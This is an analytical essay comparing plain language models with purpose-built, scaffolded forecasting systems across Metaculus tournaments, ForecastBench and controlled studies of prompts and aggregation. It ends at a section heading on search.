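GPT-5.1's lead over GPT-5.2 is probably noise. If the two bots' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from about −2.7 to 8.1. Even the difference between first and twelfth place is not quite significant. The order also reverses at the standard reasoning setting, where GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 by 1.9 points, and it would be odd for GPT-5.1 to have an advantage specific to forecasting that appears only with longer reasoning. Metaculus declined to call GPT-5.1 the best model.

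At a rate of 0.9 points a month, an interval of more than 5 points on either side equals about six months of progress. A single season therefore can't reliably rank two models released less than six months apart, and luck mostly determines which of this quarter's models scores best.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for o3. GPT-5.2 came out eight months later, so at the average rate of improvement it should have been about 7 points better. With high reasoning it was 0.2 points better, and the interval for that difference runs from about −4.6 to 4.9, which excludes 7. The running leaderboard showed a similar pattern in June, with o3 at 13.6, GPT-5 at 13.7 and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning at 13.4. Metaculus also found o3 the clear winner among models in the second quarter of 2025, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger ranked it first among models on ForecastBench's questions about data series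 that October, before the list included GPT-5.

So o3 seems to forecast better than its general capability would suggest, or its successors seem to forecast worse than theirs would. That could reflect a real skill that OpenAI's later training failed to improve. Metaculus suggests another possibility, that the standard prompt suits some models better than others. In that case, giving each model a prompt designed for it would remove some of the gap.

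Rankings also differ from one set of questions to another. Claude Opus 4.5 led the running leaderboard in June, but neither of its two bots was in the top 12 in the spring tournament. Different questions, missed forecasts or chance could each explain the difference.

Reasoning settings had a more consistent effect in the tournament. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting won every time. If the setting made no difference, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be 0.4%, although the comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 6.8 points, equivalent to more than seven months of average progress. Forecasting clearly benefits from higher reasoning, a general feature that users also turn on for maths and programming, even though small differences between general models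 don't show up in the ranking.

### Comparisons with a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a more direct test because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared models' ECI scores with their forecasts of a simulated world. They had AI players compete at Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, and stopped each game partway through. They then gave language models a written report on the state of the game and asked what would happen next. The games were new, so the models could not have trained on the answers.

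On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60, more capable models tended to have better Brier scores. The rank correlation with the ECI was 0.45 across 27 models. This is lower than the 0.73 typical between general benchmarks, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Errors in the ECI lower the correlation by putting some pairs of models in the wrong order. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Flash a score of 150.7 (range 146.1 to 157.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 155.1 (range 152.5 to 163.0). These ranges overlap, so the true order of the two models could be the reverse.

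The result changed when Merrill and colleagues asked for a range of values instead of a yes or no. Each model gave five percentiles, such as the amount of money that the Romans had a 90% chance of staying below. More capable models did better at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42).

Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

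CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a week, and two models both give an 80% chance that the weekly count will be above 1,000 in five months. Cases then fall to 100 a week, so both models get a Brier score of 0.64, and a benchmark with only this yes-or-no question would rate them as equal. But if one model gave a 10% chance to more than 5,000 cases and the other gave a 10% chance to more than 500,000, the second has a far worse CRPS.

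Like the second model, more capable models tended to notice exponential growth and project it further, so their 90th percentiles were much too high when the growth stopped. Their 10th percentiles changed little. To check the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics and showed models the first 60 steps as unlabelled numbers. The correlation between the ECI and accuracy was −0.62. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth followed by the same kind of crash, the correlation was 0.61.

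The pattern also appears in real data. Merrill and colleagues tested models on 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, without selecting for unusual outbreaks. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation 0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Brier scores calculated from these forecasts showed no decline.

Unlabelled numbers are an artificial test, however, and models can often do better when the prompt identifies what they are forecasting. When the prompt named the country and start date of a Covid-19 outbreak, the correlation rose from −0.49 to 0.39. For measles at 20 weeks, telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease nearly removed the effect. Such context made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its response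 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and the median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

CRPS has no upper limit, so a few such errors can dominate a model's average. The negative correlations may therefore be less general than they look, but the scoring is still fair if someone will use the forecasts to order vaccines or set interest rates. General progress evidently improves some kinds of forecast much more reliably than others, and long-range forecasts of fast-growing quantities are a plausible target for dedicated work.

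Existing benchmarks provide little evidence about such forecasts. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of ForecastBench questions have resolved, most of them with short horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in pointing out the benchmark's weaknesses, but the short horizons matter because the measles correlation reversed as the horizon grew. The institute planned to add questions about percentiles in autumn 2026.

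It is hard to tell how well the newest models forecast, because ForecastBench lists a model only after 50 days and Metaculus scores depend on questions resolving. OpenForecaster compared five models from 2026 in an 88-day simulation, giving them only news published up to the simulated date. GPT-5.5 did best, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. However, the models ran inside different coding tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of its tool. By December 2026 the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, and there appears to be no public forecasting score for that model on its own. Claims that forecasting has kept pace with the general progress of late 2026 are therefore still extrapolations.

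### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues developed a method that fits this problem well, although they designed it for AI safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they asked whether such benchmarks measure safety or just general capability under another name. Their method has three steps:

1. Test many models on a set of standard capability benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale.
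2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Calculate the correlation between the capability score and the benchmark in question.

If scores on a forecasting benchmark have a correlation close to 1 with general capability, they will improve as general models do, and a good result is weak evidence of anything more specific. Progress will probably need dedicated forecasting work if the correlation is close to zero.

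Ren and colleagues also looked at calibration, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. The Brier score had a correlation with accuracy on the exam of 95.5% for chat models and 98.6% for base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures calibration alone, had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1% for chat models and 2.5% for base models.

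The difference arises because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and the refinement term reflects how well the forecasts separate what happens from what doesn't. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that answers 90% correctly and always states 90%, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A third model that answers 80% correctly and always states 90% scores 0.17, and only 0.01 of that comes from miscalibration. So when models differ widely in knowledge, the Brier score mostly measures knowledge.

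By this standard, a forecasting benchmark that uses Brier scores mainly tracks general capability, while calibration is a partly separate skill. But the MMLU figures don't apply directly to forecasts of future events. An exam question has a known answer, so a well-informed model can be almost certain, whereas even an excellent forecaster often has to say 60%. The differences between good forecasters are also much smaller. GPT-4.5 was only 0.02 Brier points behind the superforecasters, so a calibration error worth 0.01 would equal half the gap.

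Metaculus reports that a statistical correction for calibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in early 2025. That equals a year of progress on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, although the two used different questions. Calibration is a good candidate for dedicated work because it is easy to correct and doesn't reliably improve with general capability.

Scaffolds could still improve forecasts even if forecasting accuracy correlated highly with general capability. If a scaffold added 8 points to every model's score, the models' ranking and the correlation would stay the same.

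### Forecasting inside general training

All these comparisons attribute a plain model's score to general progress, but its developer may have trained it on forecasting data, such as the set that Karger and colleagues publish. Testing models on live questions doesn't rule this out, because a company can train on thousands of last year's questions and improve at this year's. AI companies are interested in the results, since xAI and Google DeepMind both have entries on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

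If only one company did dedicated forecasting work, its models might forecast better than their ECI scores would predict. o3 fits this pattern, but so would a model that happened to suit the prompt. If every company did such work, no model would stand out, and forecasting accuracy would still rise with the ECI. That correlation would look like evidence that forecasting improves without dedicated work.

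Training general models on forecasting questions would make dedicated work look less valuable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2 of the 0.9 points gained each month come from such training. A scaffold that adds 8 points would be about nine months ahead of current plain models, but more than eleven months ahead of the same models without that training. To measure the actual contribution, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with forecasting questions and one without.

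## Purpose-built forecasters against plain models in live contests

Metaculus enters plain bots in its own tournaments, and outside builders compete against them with any system they like. In the first year the plain bots beat nearly all the outside entries, but since autumn 2025 a group of purpose-built forecasters has finished ahead of every plain bot.

### The season record

The table below comes from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last two columns score a team of the best bots against a team of Pros. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

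| Season | Best plain bot | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o, 4th | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview, 6th | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | o1, 1st | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | o3, 2nd | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th (a version with agentic search came 10th) | No Pro team | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning, 18th | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

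Plain models have fallen in the rankings of Metaculus's bot tournaments since early 2025. That season, OpenAI's o1, running Metaculus's single prompt, was the best bot in a tournament with 34 bot makers, according to Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, which suggested that scaffolds added nothing. In fall 2025 the best plain bot came 14th. Metaculus sometimes gives its best result for that season as 10th place, but the model in that bot chose its own searches, so it was partly scaffolded. In spring 2026 the best plain bot came 18th, behind 17 bots made by outside builders.

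The number of entrants kept growing, so these places need to be read relative to the size of the field. Second out of 96 in Q2 2025 is roughly the top 2%. In the next two seasons, 14th out of 134 and 18th out of 173 are both just outside the top 10%. Relative to the field, then, the plain bots dropped in the rankings once, in the second half of 2025, and then roughly held their position.

One possible reason is that outside builders caught up by using stronger models. Metaculus found that the choice of model made the biggest difference to a bot's score in the first four tournaments, so a scaffold around an older model could easily lose to a plain bot with a newer one. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model (one of the strongest available), and differences between scaffolds began to show.

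Metaculus also suggests that newer models have become better at using scaffolds. If so, the value of a good scaffold has grown since early 2025 and may keep growing. Another possibility is that builders only caught up by switching to newer models. In that case, a good scaffold was worth about as much in early 2025 as it is now, but their older models had obscured its value. The tournament rankings fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would require running the same scaffold on both o1 and GPT-5.

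Metaculus also kept one plain GPT-4o bot unchanged as a control. Metaculus reports that the bot came 4th in its first season, 17th in its second and 44th, second to last, in its third. Its forecasts did not necessarily get worse, because a bot loses places whenever the others improve. The fall from near the top to near the bottom took only six months, as other bots used some combination of better models and better scaffolds.

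### The nine-month estimate

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in general models. In fall 2025, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Plain models gain about 0.9 points a month, so those leads equal 5.6 to 12.2 months of progress. On a yes-or-no question, a 5-point gain is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 60% to 63%, and an 11-point gain is like raising it from 60% to 67%.

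The calculation divides a gap in tournament peer scores by a trend in Metaculus's skill score, which is a different scale. This is less of a problem than it seems. If two forecasters, A and B, answer the same question in a pool of N forecasters, the difference between their peer scores is

peer(A) − peer(B) = 100 × N/(N − 1) × ln(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Everyone else in the pool has dropped out of the formula, except for a factor that is only 1.008 in a field of 134. A gap within one tournament is therefore almost the same as a head-to-head result, and the skill score also comes from head-to-head results. The conversion still assumes that the two sets of questions left about the same room for skill.

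The formula works only within a single table. In spring 2026, for example, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points in the table of only Metaculus's bots, while the overall winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 in the table of all bots. These averages can't be compared because the opponents were different.

However, the full table gives a lower limit for the lead. Metaculus ranks bots by total points, and the tenth-placed bot had 3,750. GPT-5.1, the best plain bot, came 18th, so it had fewer than that. It answered 295 questions, so it averaged less than 12.7 points per question. The top five bots averaged 17.7, a lead of at least 5 points, which is equivalent to about five and a half months.

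Some of that lead came from newer models rather than scaffolds. Metaculus froze its own bots for the season, but outside builders could switch to newer models at any time. All of the top ten outside builders who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.2 or later in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. At the usual rate of improvement, a model four months newer than GPT-5.1 would score 3.6 points higher. The fall comparison is cleaner because both sides used GPT-5.

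But the fall comparison uses the five bots with the best final scores, and some of them were probably lucky. In spring, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 40 scaffolded bots were all equally good and had independent errors of that size, the best five would still average 3.5 points more than the whole group. In this extreme case, luck would account for most of a 5-point lead and about a third of an 11-point lead.

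The bots clearly differ in skill, though. In spring, Metaculus chose its team of ten bots using only the questions it had not given to the Pros, then scored all the bots on the 99 questions the Pros had answered. Six of the ten placed in the top ten again, when fewer than one would be expected to by luck alone. No plain bot made the top ten on those 99 questions either. If luck contributed half as much as in the extreme case, the fall lead would shrink to between 3 and 9 points, or roughly four to ten months.

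The estimate is too low as a measure of all dedicated work, because the plain bot already searches the news and averages five forecasts. The nine months are the gain from replacing that simple pipeline with an elaborate one.

Some of the gain may also come from fixing flaws in the simple pipeline. Several prize winners in fall 2025 complained about how Metaculus's template handled numeric questions, which made up 31% of the spring tournament. Ordinary bugs can also lose many points. The builder of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in fall 2025, traced a loss of 80 points on a single question to a unit error, and about 150 more to ten missed questions. Over 300 questions, these losses come to almost 0.8 points per question, equivalent to nearly a month of general progress. Fixing such problems is useful but doesn't require forecasting insight, and any competent programmer or,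 increasingly, a coding agent could do it.

Metaculus found that prize winners in fall 2025 also made more model calls, about 28 per question compared with 7 for non-winners, and that the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question while the bottom half spent $0.50. Extra computation can raise scores even without a scaffold. Turning up GPT-5.1's reasoning setting raised its score by 6.8 points in the spring tournament, more than the low end of the scaffold estimate. A fairer test would give the plain bot the same budget to think longer or run more times. Even at $1.40 per question, a season of 300 questions costs about $420, so a user who cares about the answers could easily afford either approach.

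By July 2026 the estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that scaffolds had become more valuable since. Some of them sell scaffolds, but a few top human forecasters also said they were no longer confident of beating the bots. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models about six months behind specialised ones. The smaller gap could reflect faster progress in plain models rather than less useful scaffolds, because an 8-point gain would equal six months of progress instead of nine if plain models started improving by 1.3 points a month.

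### What the builders report

After fall 2025, Metaculus asked builders how they had made their bots and compared the answers with the bots' scores. Of the 39 builders who replied, 29 had won prizes, according to the *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*.

Bots that used more research sources tended to do better. The correlation between the number of sources and the total score was 0.42, though with 39 bots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. Winners used 1.75 sources on average, while non-winners used one. No search service was consistently better than the others, so the benefit seems to come from using several.

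Development time had almost no correlation with the score (0.08). Some of the top ten bots had taken less than 40 hours to build, and others more than four months of full-time work. If skilled effort produced the lead over plain models, more effort should have produced a bigger lead. Some effort did seem necessary, since the non-winners had mostly spent very little time and everyone who reported at least 80 hours won a prize. But three quarters of all respondents won prizes, which makes the 80-hour group's result weaker evidence. The sample is also consistent with a moderate correlation, up to about 0.4.

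The spring 2026 survey gives reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots against their scores, and four of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* describes the analysis as mainly a way to generate hypotheses. The highest correlation, again 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

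So the strongest predictor of success in spring was the use of a general model, GPT-5.4, although it was not statistically significant. A builder who switches to a new model within weeks of its release probably also fixes bugs quickly, reads the bot's logs and adds search services, and the survey can't separate the effect of GPT-5.4 from the effect of these habits. The same problem applies to research sources in the fall survey. Metaculus advises working on research, including good web scraping, before working on reasoning, based partly on its judgment of where the field is heading. That fits the idea that general models already reason well and that a scaffold helps most by giving them facts.

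Small teams have done well throughout. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten outside bots in spring 2026, and in Q2 2025 students or hobbyists built the top three, just ahead of the start-ups, as Metaculus reported. The start-ups may keep their best systems for paying customers.

### Bots against Pros

Metaculus also compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. In Q2 2025 the bots scored −20.03 (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41), which is like giving the actual outcome 49% when the Pros give it 60%. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37), which is like giving it 59% when the Pros give it 60%.

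The improvement of 18.8 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 28, is too large to be noise. The two seasons were about nine and a half months apart, so plain models should have gained 8 or 9 points in that time. Several things besides scaffolds also changed between the seasons, so the remaining 10 points may not be due to scaffolds alone.

The questions also changed. Judging by the published intervals, the typical spread of scores across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. The bots may have stopped making huge mistakes, or the spring questions may have left less room for large errors. The starting point is uncertain too. The bots' scores moved between −8.9 and −20.0 over the first four tournaments without a clear trend, and Metaculus notes that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. In that case, the improvement was 14 points.

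The composition of the team changed as well. A plain o3 bot finished second in Q2 2025, so it was probably on that season's team, whereas the spring team had no plain bots. The spring team's bots also used better models than any bot had in Q2 2025. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of general progress and dedicated work. Metaculus could separate the two with data it already has, because its plain bots answered the same 99 questions as the Pros. Scoring a team of ten plain bots, chosen in the same way, against the same people would show how much of the gap general models had closed without dedicated forecasting work.

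Individual bots trail the Pros by more than the bot team does. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported another near-tie in December. The bot team scored −0.26 against the Pros, and only four of the Pros beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depended on choosing good bots. The top team had gained one point since spring, but the p-value of 0.784 implies a margin of about seven points either way. Plain models should have gained 3 or 4 points in those months, and the result neither confirms nor rules out a gain of that size.

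### The Metaculus Cup and the length of the lead

Plain bots have ranked high in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with hundreds of people, partly because many entrants answer only a few questions. A plain o1 bot came 25th against 617 people in early 2025, and plain bots came 37th of 551 that summer, 23rd of 539 in the fall and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the three later results were 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54, all below the middle.

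Purpose-built bots did much better in the same contests. Mantic, a British start-up, came fourth in the fall 2025 Cup, according to the news article *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026). Preseen, another start-up, came third in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a bot won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other bots came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given this a 15% chance.

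Jeffrey Liang built the winning forecaster alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This matches the survey finding that more development time doesn't reliably improve scores. It also suggests that the dedicated work needed to beat plain models takes little time or money, at least for someone with the right skills.

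A single Cup has only about fifty questions, too few to rank the leading systems. On 20 August, bots were first, fourth and fifth in the table published in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Two weeks later, bots were first, second and fifth. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th by July, a season after the company placed third. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

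The dated results give some idea of how long a purpose-built forecaster can stay ahead of plain models. The best early example is pgodzinai, which its maker built in less than 40 hours. In Q4 2024 it did so well that Metaculus's selection method left it as the only member of the bot team, compared with nine bots the season before. The best plain bot in Q4 came sixth. The next season, plain o1 beat every purpose-built entry, so pgodzinai's lead over the best plain model lasted about three months.

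Purpose-built forecasters have kept their leads longer since then. The open-source nostreambot came 9th in fall 2025 and 11th in spring 2026, ahead of every plain bot both times. Mantic finished well ahead of the best plain bot in the fall 2025 Cup and again in the spring bot tournament, where it came 4th. Both systems stayed ahead of the plain bots for at least two seasons in a row, or roughly eight months. Pgodzinai also returned to 7th place in spring 2026, well above the plain bots that had overtaken it a year earlier.

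Metaculus lets builders change their bots' models and prompts during a season, and most successful ones do. The results are therefore evidence only about scaffolds whose owners maintain them. No tournament has tested an old scaffold with its old model against new plain models. The unchanged GPT-4o bot fell from 4th to 44th in six months, which suggests that such a system would not stay competitive for long.

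### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard accepts entries that use any tools, extra data or training. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on it. The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no real evidence of a difference. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no identified system had done before.

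Cassi's scaffold breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. The institute described nearly the same design in January and says that Cassi later improved how the system gathers and organises information. Some of Cassi's rise may therefore come from better engineering, but the institute's account doesn't include a test of the old pipeline with the new models.

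The other entries near the top make it harder to credit scaffolds in particular. xAI and Google DeepMind build general models, and xAI's January entry used a fairly light scaffold of search, a programming tool and averaging. If such entries come close to Cassi, an elaborate pipeline may add little on this benchmark. But the companies may have trained their models on forecasting questions, so these entries don't isolate the effect of general progress either.

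Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each made one set of forecasts, mostly working alone. They usually discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. Developers have since had two years to improve the AI systems. The institute adjusts statistically for the people and the newer systems having answered different questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

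The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI systems equal a team of superforecasters working normally today. It matters less for comparing scaffolds with plain models, because both are measured against the same frozen human score and could be compared without one. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 that would replace the old human scores, but Good Judgment expects the same faults if people again work alone and forecast only once.

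Good Judgment also complained about the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records can settle these questions, which makes them similar to the automatically generated data questions on which AI already does well. A scaffold that is good at looking things up may have a bigger advantage on them than on questions about an unprecedented diplomatic crisis, for example.

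### Beating the market price

Entrants receive a market price with each market question, so Dominus asked whether their forecasts improve on it. On these questions, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries would look better or worse than the market by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

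Without the correction, two entries look significantly better than the market. Cassi's May 2026 entry beat it by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that if about 90 of the entries were as good as the market, chance alone would make about two look significantly better.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are still fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark before it had any results. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it topped the leaderboard, using largely the same forecasts that Dominus then tested. Picking the best of hundreds of entries and retesting it on the same data doesn't remove the luck that helped it get there. Cassi may well be better than the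 market, but testing it on new questions would provide much stronger evidence.

On ForecastBench's index in August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, while copying the market price given in the prompt scored 70.9. That price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, and a scaffold with web access can look up a newer one. Copying the price on the due date would have scored 72.3. If Cassi looked up current prices, that could account for one to two points of its lead over copying the price in the prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 239 scored no better than copying the newer price would have.

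Leads on this index are also hard to convert into months of progress. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their result against the market had not changed. The scale had shifted because it depends on how well markets do across all the questions in the pool. Comparing an AI entry from August with the human score from April would therefore make AI look further behind than it was.

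Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI forecaster on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but on a single event a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006 Brier points. A long series of such decisions would be more convincing.

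Many of the 442 entries are plain models that the institute ran itself, some of them now old, so not all of the entries are failed scaffolds. But the result still sets a high standard for dedicated work where a liquid market's price is already visible for free, because a scaffold can be far better than a plain model and still be worse than that price.

Metaculus's bot tournament is less exposed to this problem. Each question is open to bots for only an hour and a half, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from them. Some questions, including the one about OpenAI's S-1, have counterparts on prediction markets, so a bot with good search may still find a price. Most questions that a company or government department would want to ask about its own plans have no such market, so a scaffold can gain a lead only by working from the evidence.

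## Controlled tests of prompts, search and aggregation

Controlled tests change one part of a forecasting bot and keep the model and questions the same. They can therefore show which part gives a bot its lead, which tournaments can't do because they compare whole systems. Most of these tests are backtests. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are Brier scores, where lower is better.

### Taking the 2024 system apart

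In a backtest on 914 questions, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best plain model (lower is better). They then removed parts of the system to see where the 0.029 gain came from. The score rose to 0.186 without the version of GPT-4 they had trained further on good forecasts, and to 0.206 when they also removed the news search. The remaining system, which used carefully chosen prompts and averaged several forecasts, beat the plain model by only 0.002. So about 0.020 of the gain came from news search and 0.007 from the extra training.

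Nobody can now cleanly test newer plain models on the same questions, because the models may have learned the answers. The closest substitute is a set of 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The best language model that Karger and colleagues tested on those questions scored 0.133, and adding news search did not help. In a backtest by Alur and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.122 on those questions without any scaffold. OpenAI released o3 fourteen months after Halawi and colleagues published their results.

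Comparisons with human forecasts suggest the same thing. The 2024 system was 0.030 behind the crowd on its questions, while o3 alone was 0.022 behind the market price in a backtest on 322 prediction markets from spring 2025. This comparison is only a rough guide because the questions differ. Still, in little more than a year, a plain model had probably overtaken the scaffolds of early 2024 running on their original models, though news search might still have helped o3.

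### Prompts

Changing a prompt takes the fewest resources of any kind of dedicated forecasting work. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that simply asked for a probability. The backtest used four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without search, on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.

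None of the 37 prompts reliably beat the control in the main analysis. The best one, which asked the model to consider how often such events happen, improved the score by 0.014, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts. Offering the model a tip didn't help. Two prompts made forecasts clearly worse: one that encouraged Bayesian reasoning (by 0.030) and one called Propose-Evaluate-Select (by 0.033).

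In a simpler analysis, three prompts helped, including two about base rates, but this analysis treated every forecast as independent even though the four models had answered the same 100 questions. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two base-rate prompts in a second study, which also included OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The improvement was only 0.004 and could easily have been due to chance. A prompt written by superforecasters, with several steps of conditional odds, made forecasts worse by 0.023.

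The Bayesian prompt may have made the models' forecasts too extreme. They were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. But this can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts made with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning were 17 points away from 50% and did slightly better than the control.

The study could have missed a modest gain from prompts, because each estimate was uncertain by about 0.01 in either direction. Some questions also left little room for reasoning, such as whether the temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. And the models had no news, so a prompt that helps a model weigh evidence had less chance to improve the forecasts. Prompting did make a difference in a test that supplied news. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models given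 the same articles forecast less accurately when the prompt presented the task as fiction.

At Metaculus, Wilson tried to automate the search for a good prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts using web research, and a forecasting model answered 112 questions with each of them. Gemini then modified and combined the five best prompts to make 25 more, and the process continued until there were 100. Wilson then tested the best few on 230 other questions.

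The questions were still open, so Wilson scored forecasts against the Metaculus community's forecast instead of the outcome. If the community gives an event a probability c and the bot gives it p, the bot's score is

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores zero, and higher is better. Copying the community on every test question would have scored 38.8, the maximum.

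| Model | Standard prompt | Better of two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The model that did worst with the standard prompt gained the most from prompt optimisation, and the one that did best gained nothing. The optimised prompts also transferred poorly between models. Those optimised for GPT-4.1 helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, also from OpenAI, but made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 worse.

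The gain for GPT-4.1 in the earlier test disappeared in a later live test. Metaculus reported that, over about 350 questions in the fall 2025 tournament, the bot with the optimised prompt averaged +2.76 points per question and the bot with the standard prompt averaged +4.71. This difference of about 2 points may be noise.

One possible reason is that the scoring formula led the optimiser to select prompts that imitate the community, including its mistakes. Suppose the community gives an event 70%, and a bot gives it 90% because it has found better evidence. The formula gives the bot −10 and a copy of the community's forecast +12. But if the true chance is 90%, the bot's forecast scores 53 on average once the question resolves, and the copy scores 36. Another possible reason is that the optimiser ran each prompt once per question, while the live bots combined five forecasts. A prompt that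 mainly prevents occasional wild answers would lose most of its advantage once forecasts are combined.

In spring 2026 the optimised bot came seventh among Metaculus's own bots. Metaculus published only the top 12, and GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt was not among them. If Metaculus entered the standard-prompt bot, it ranked below the optimised one, which would reverse the result from the fall.

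### Search

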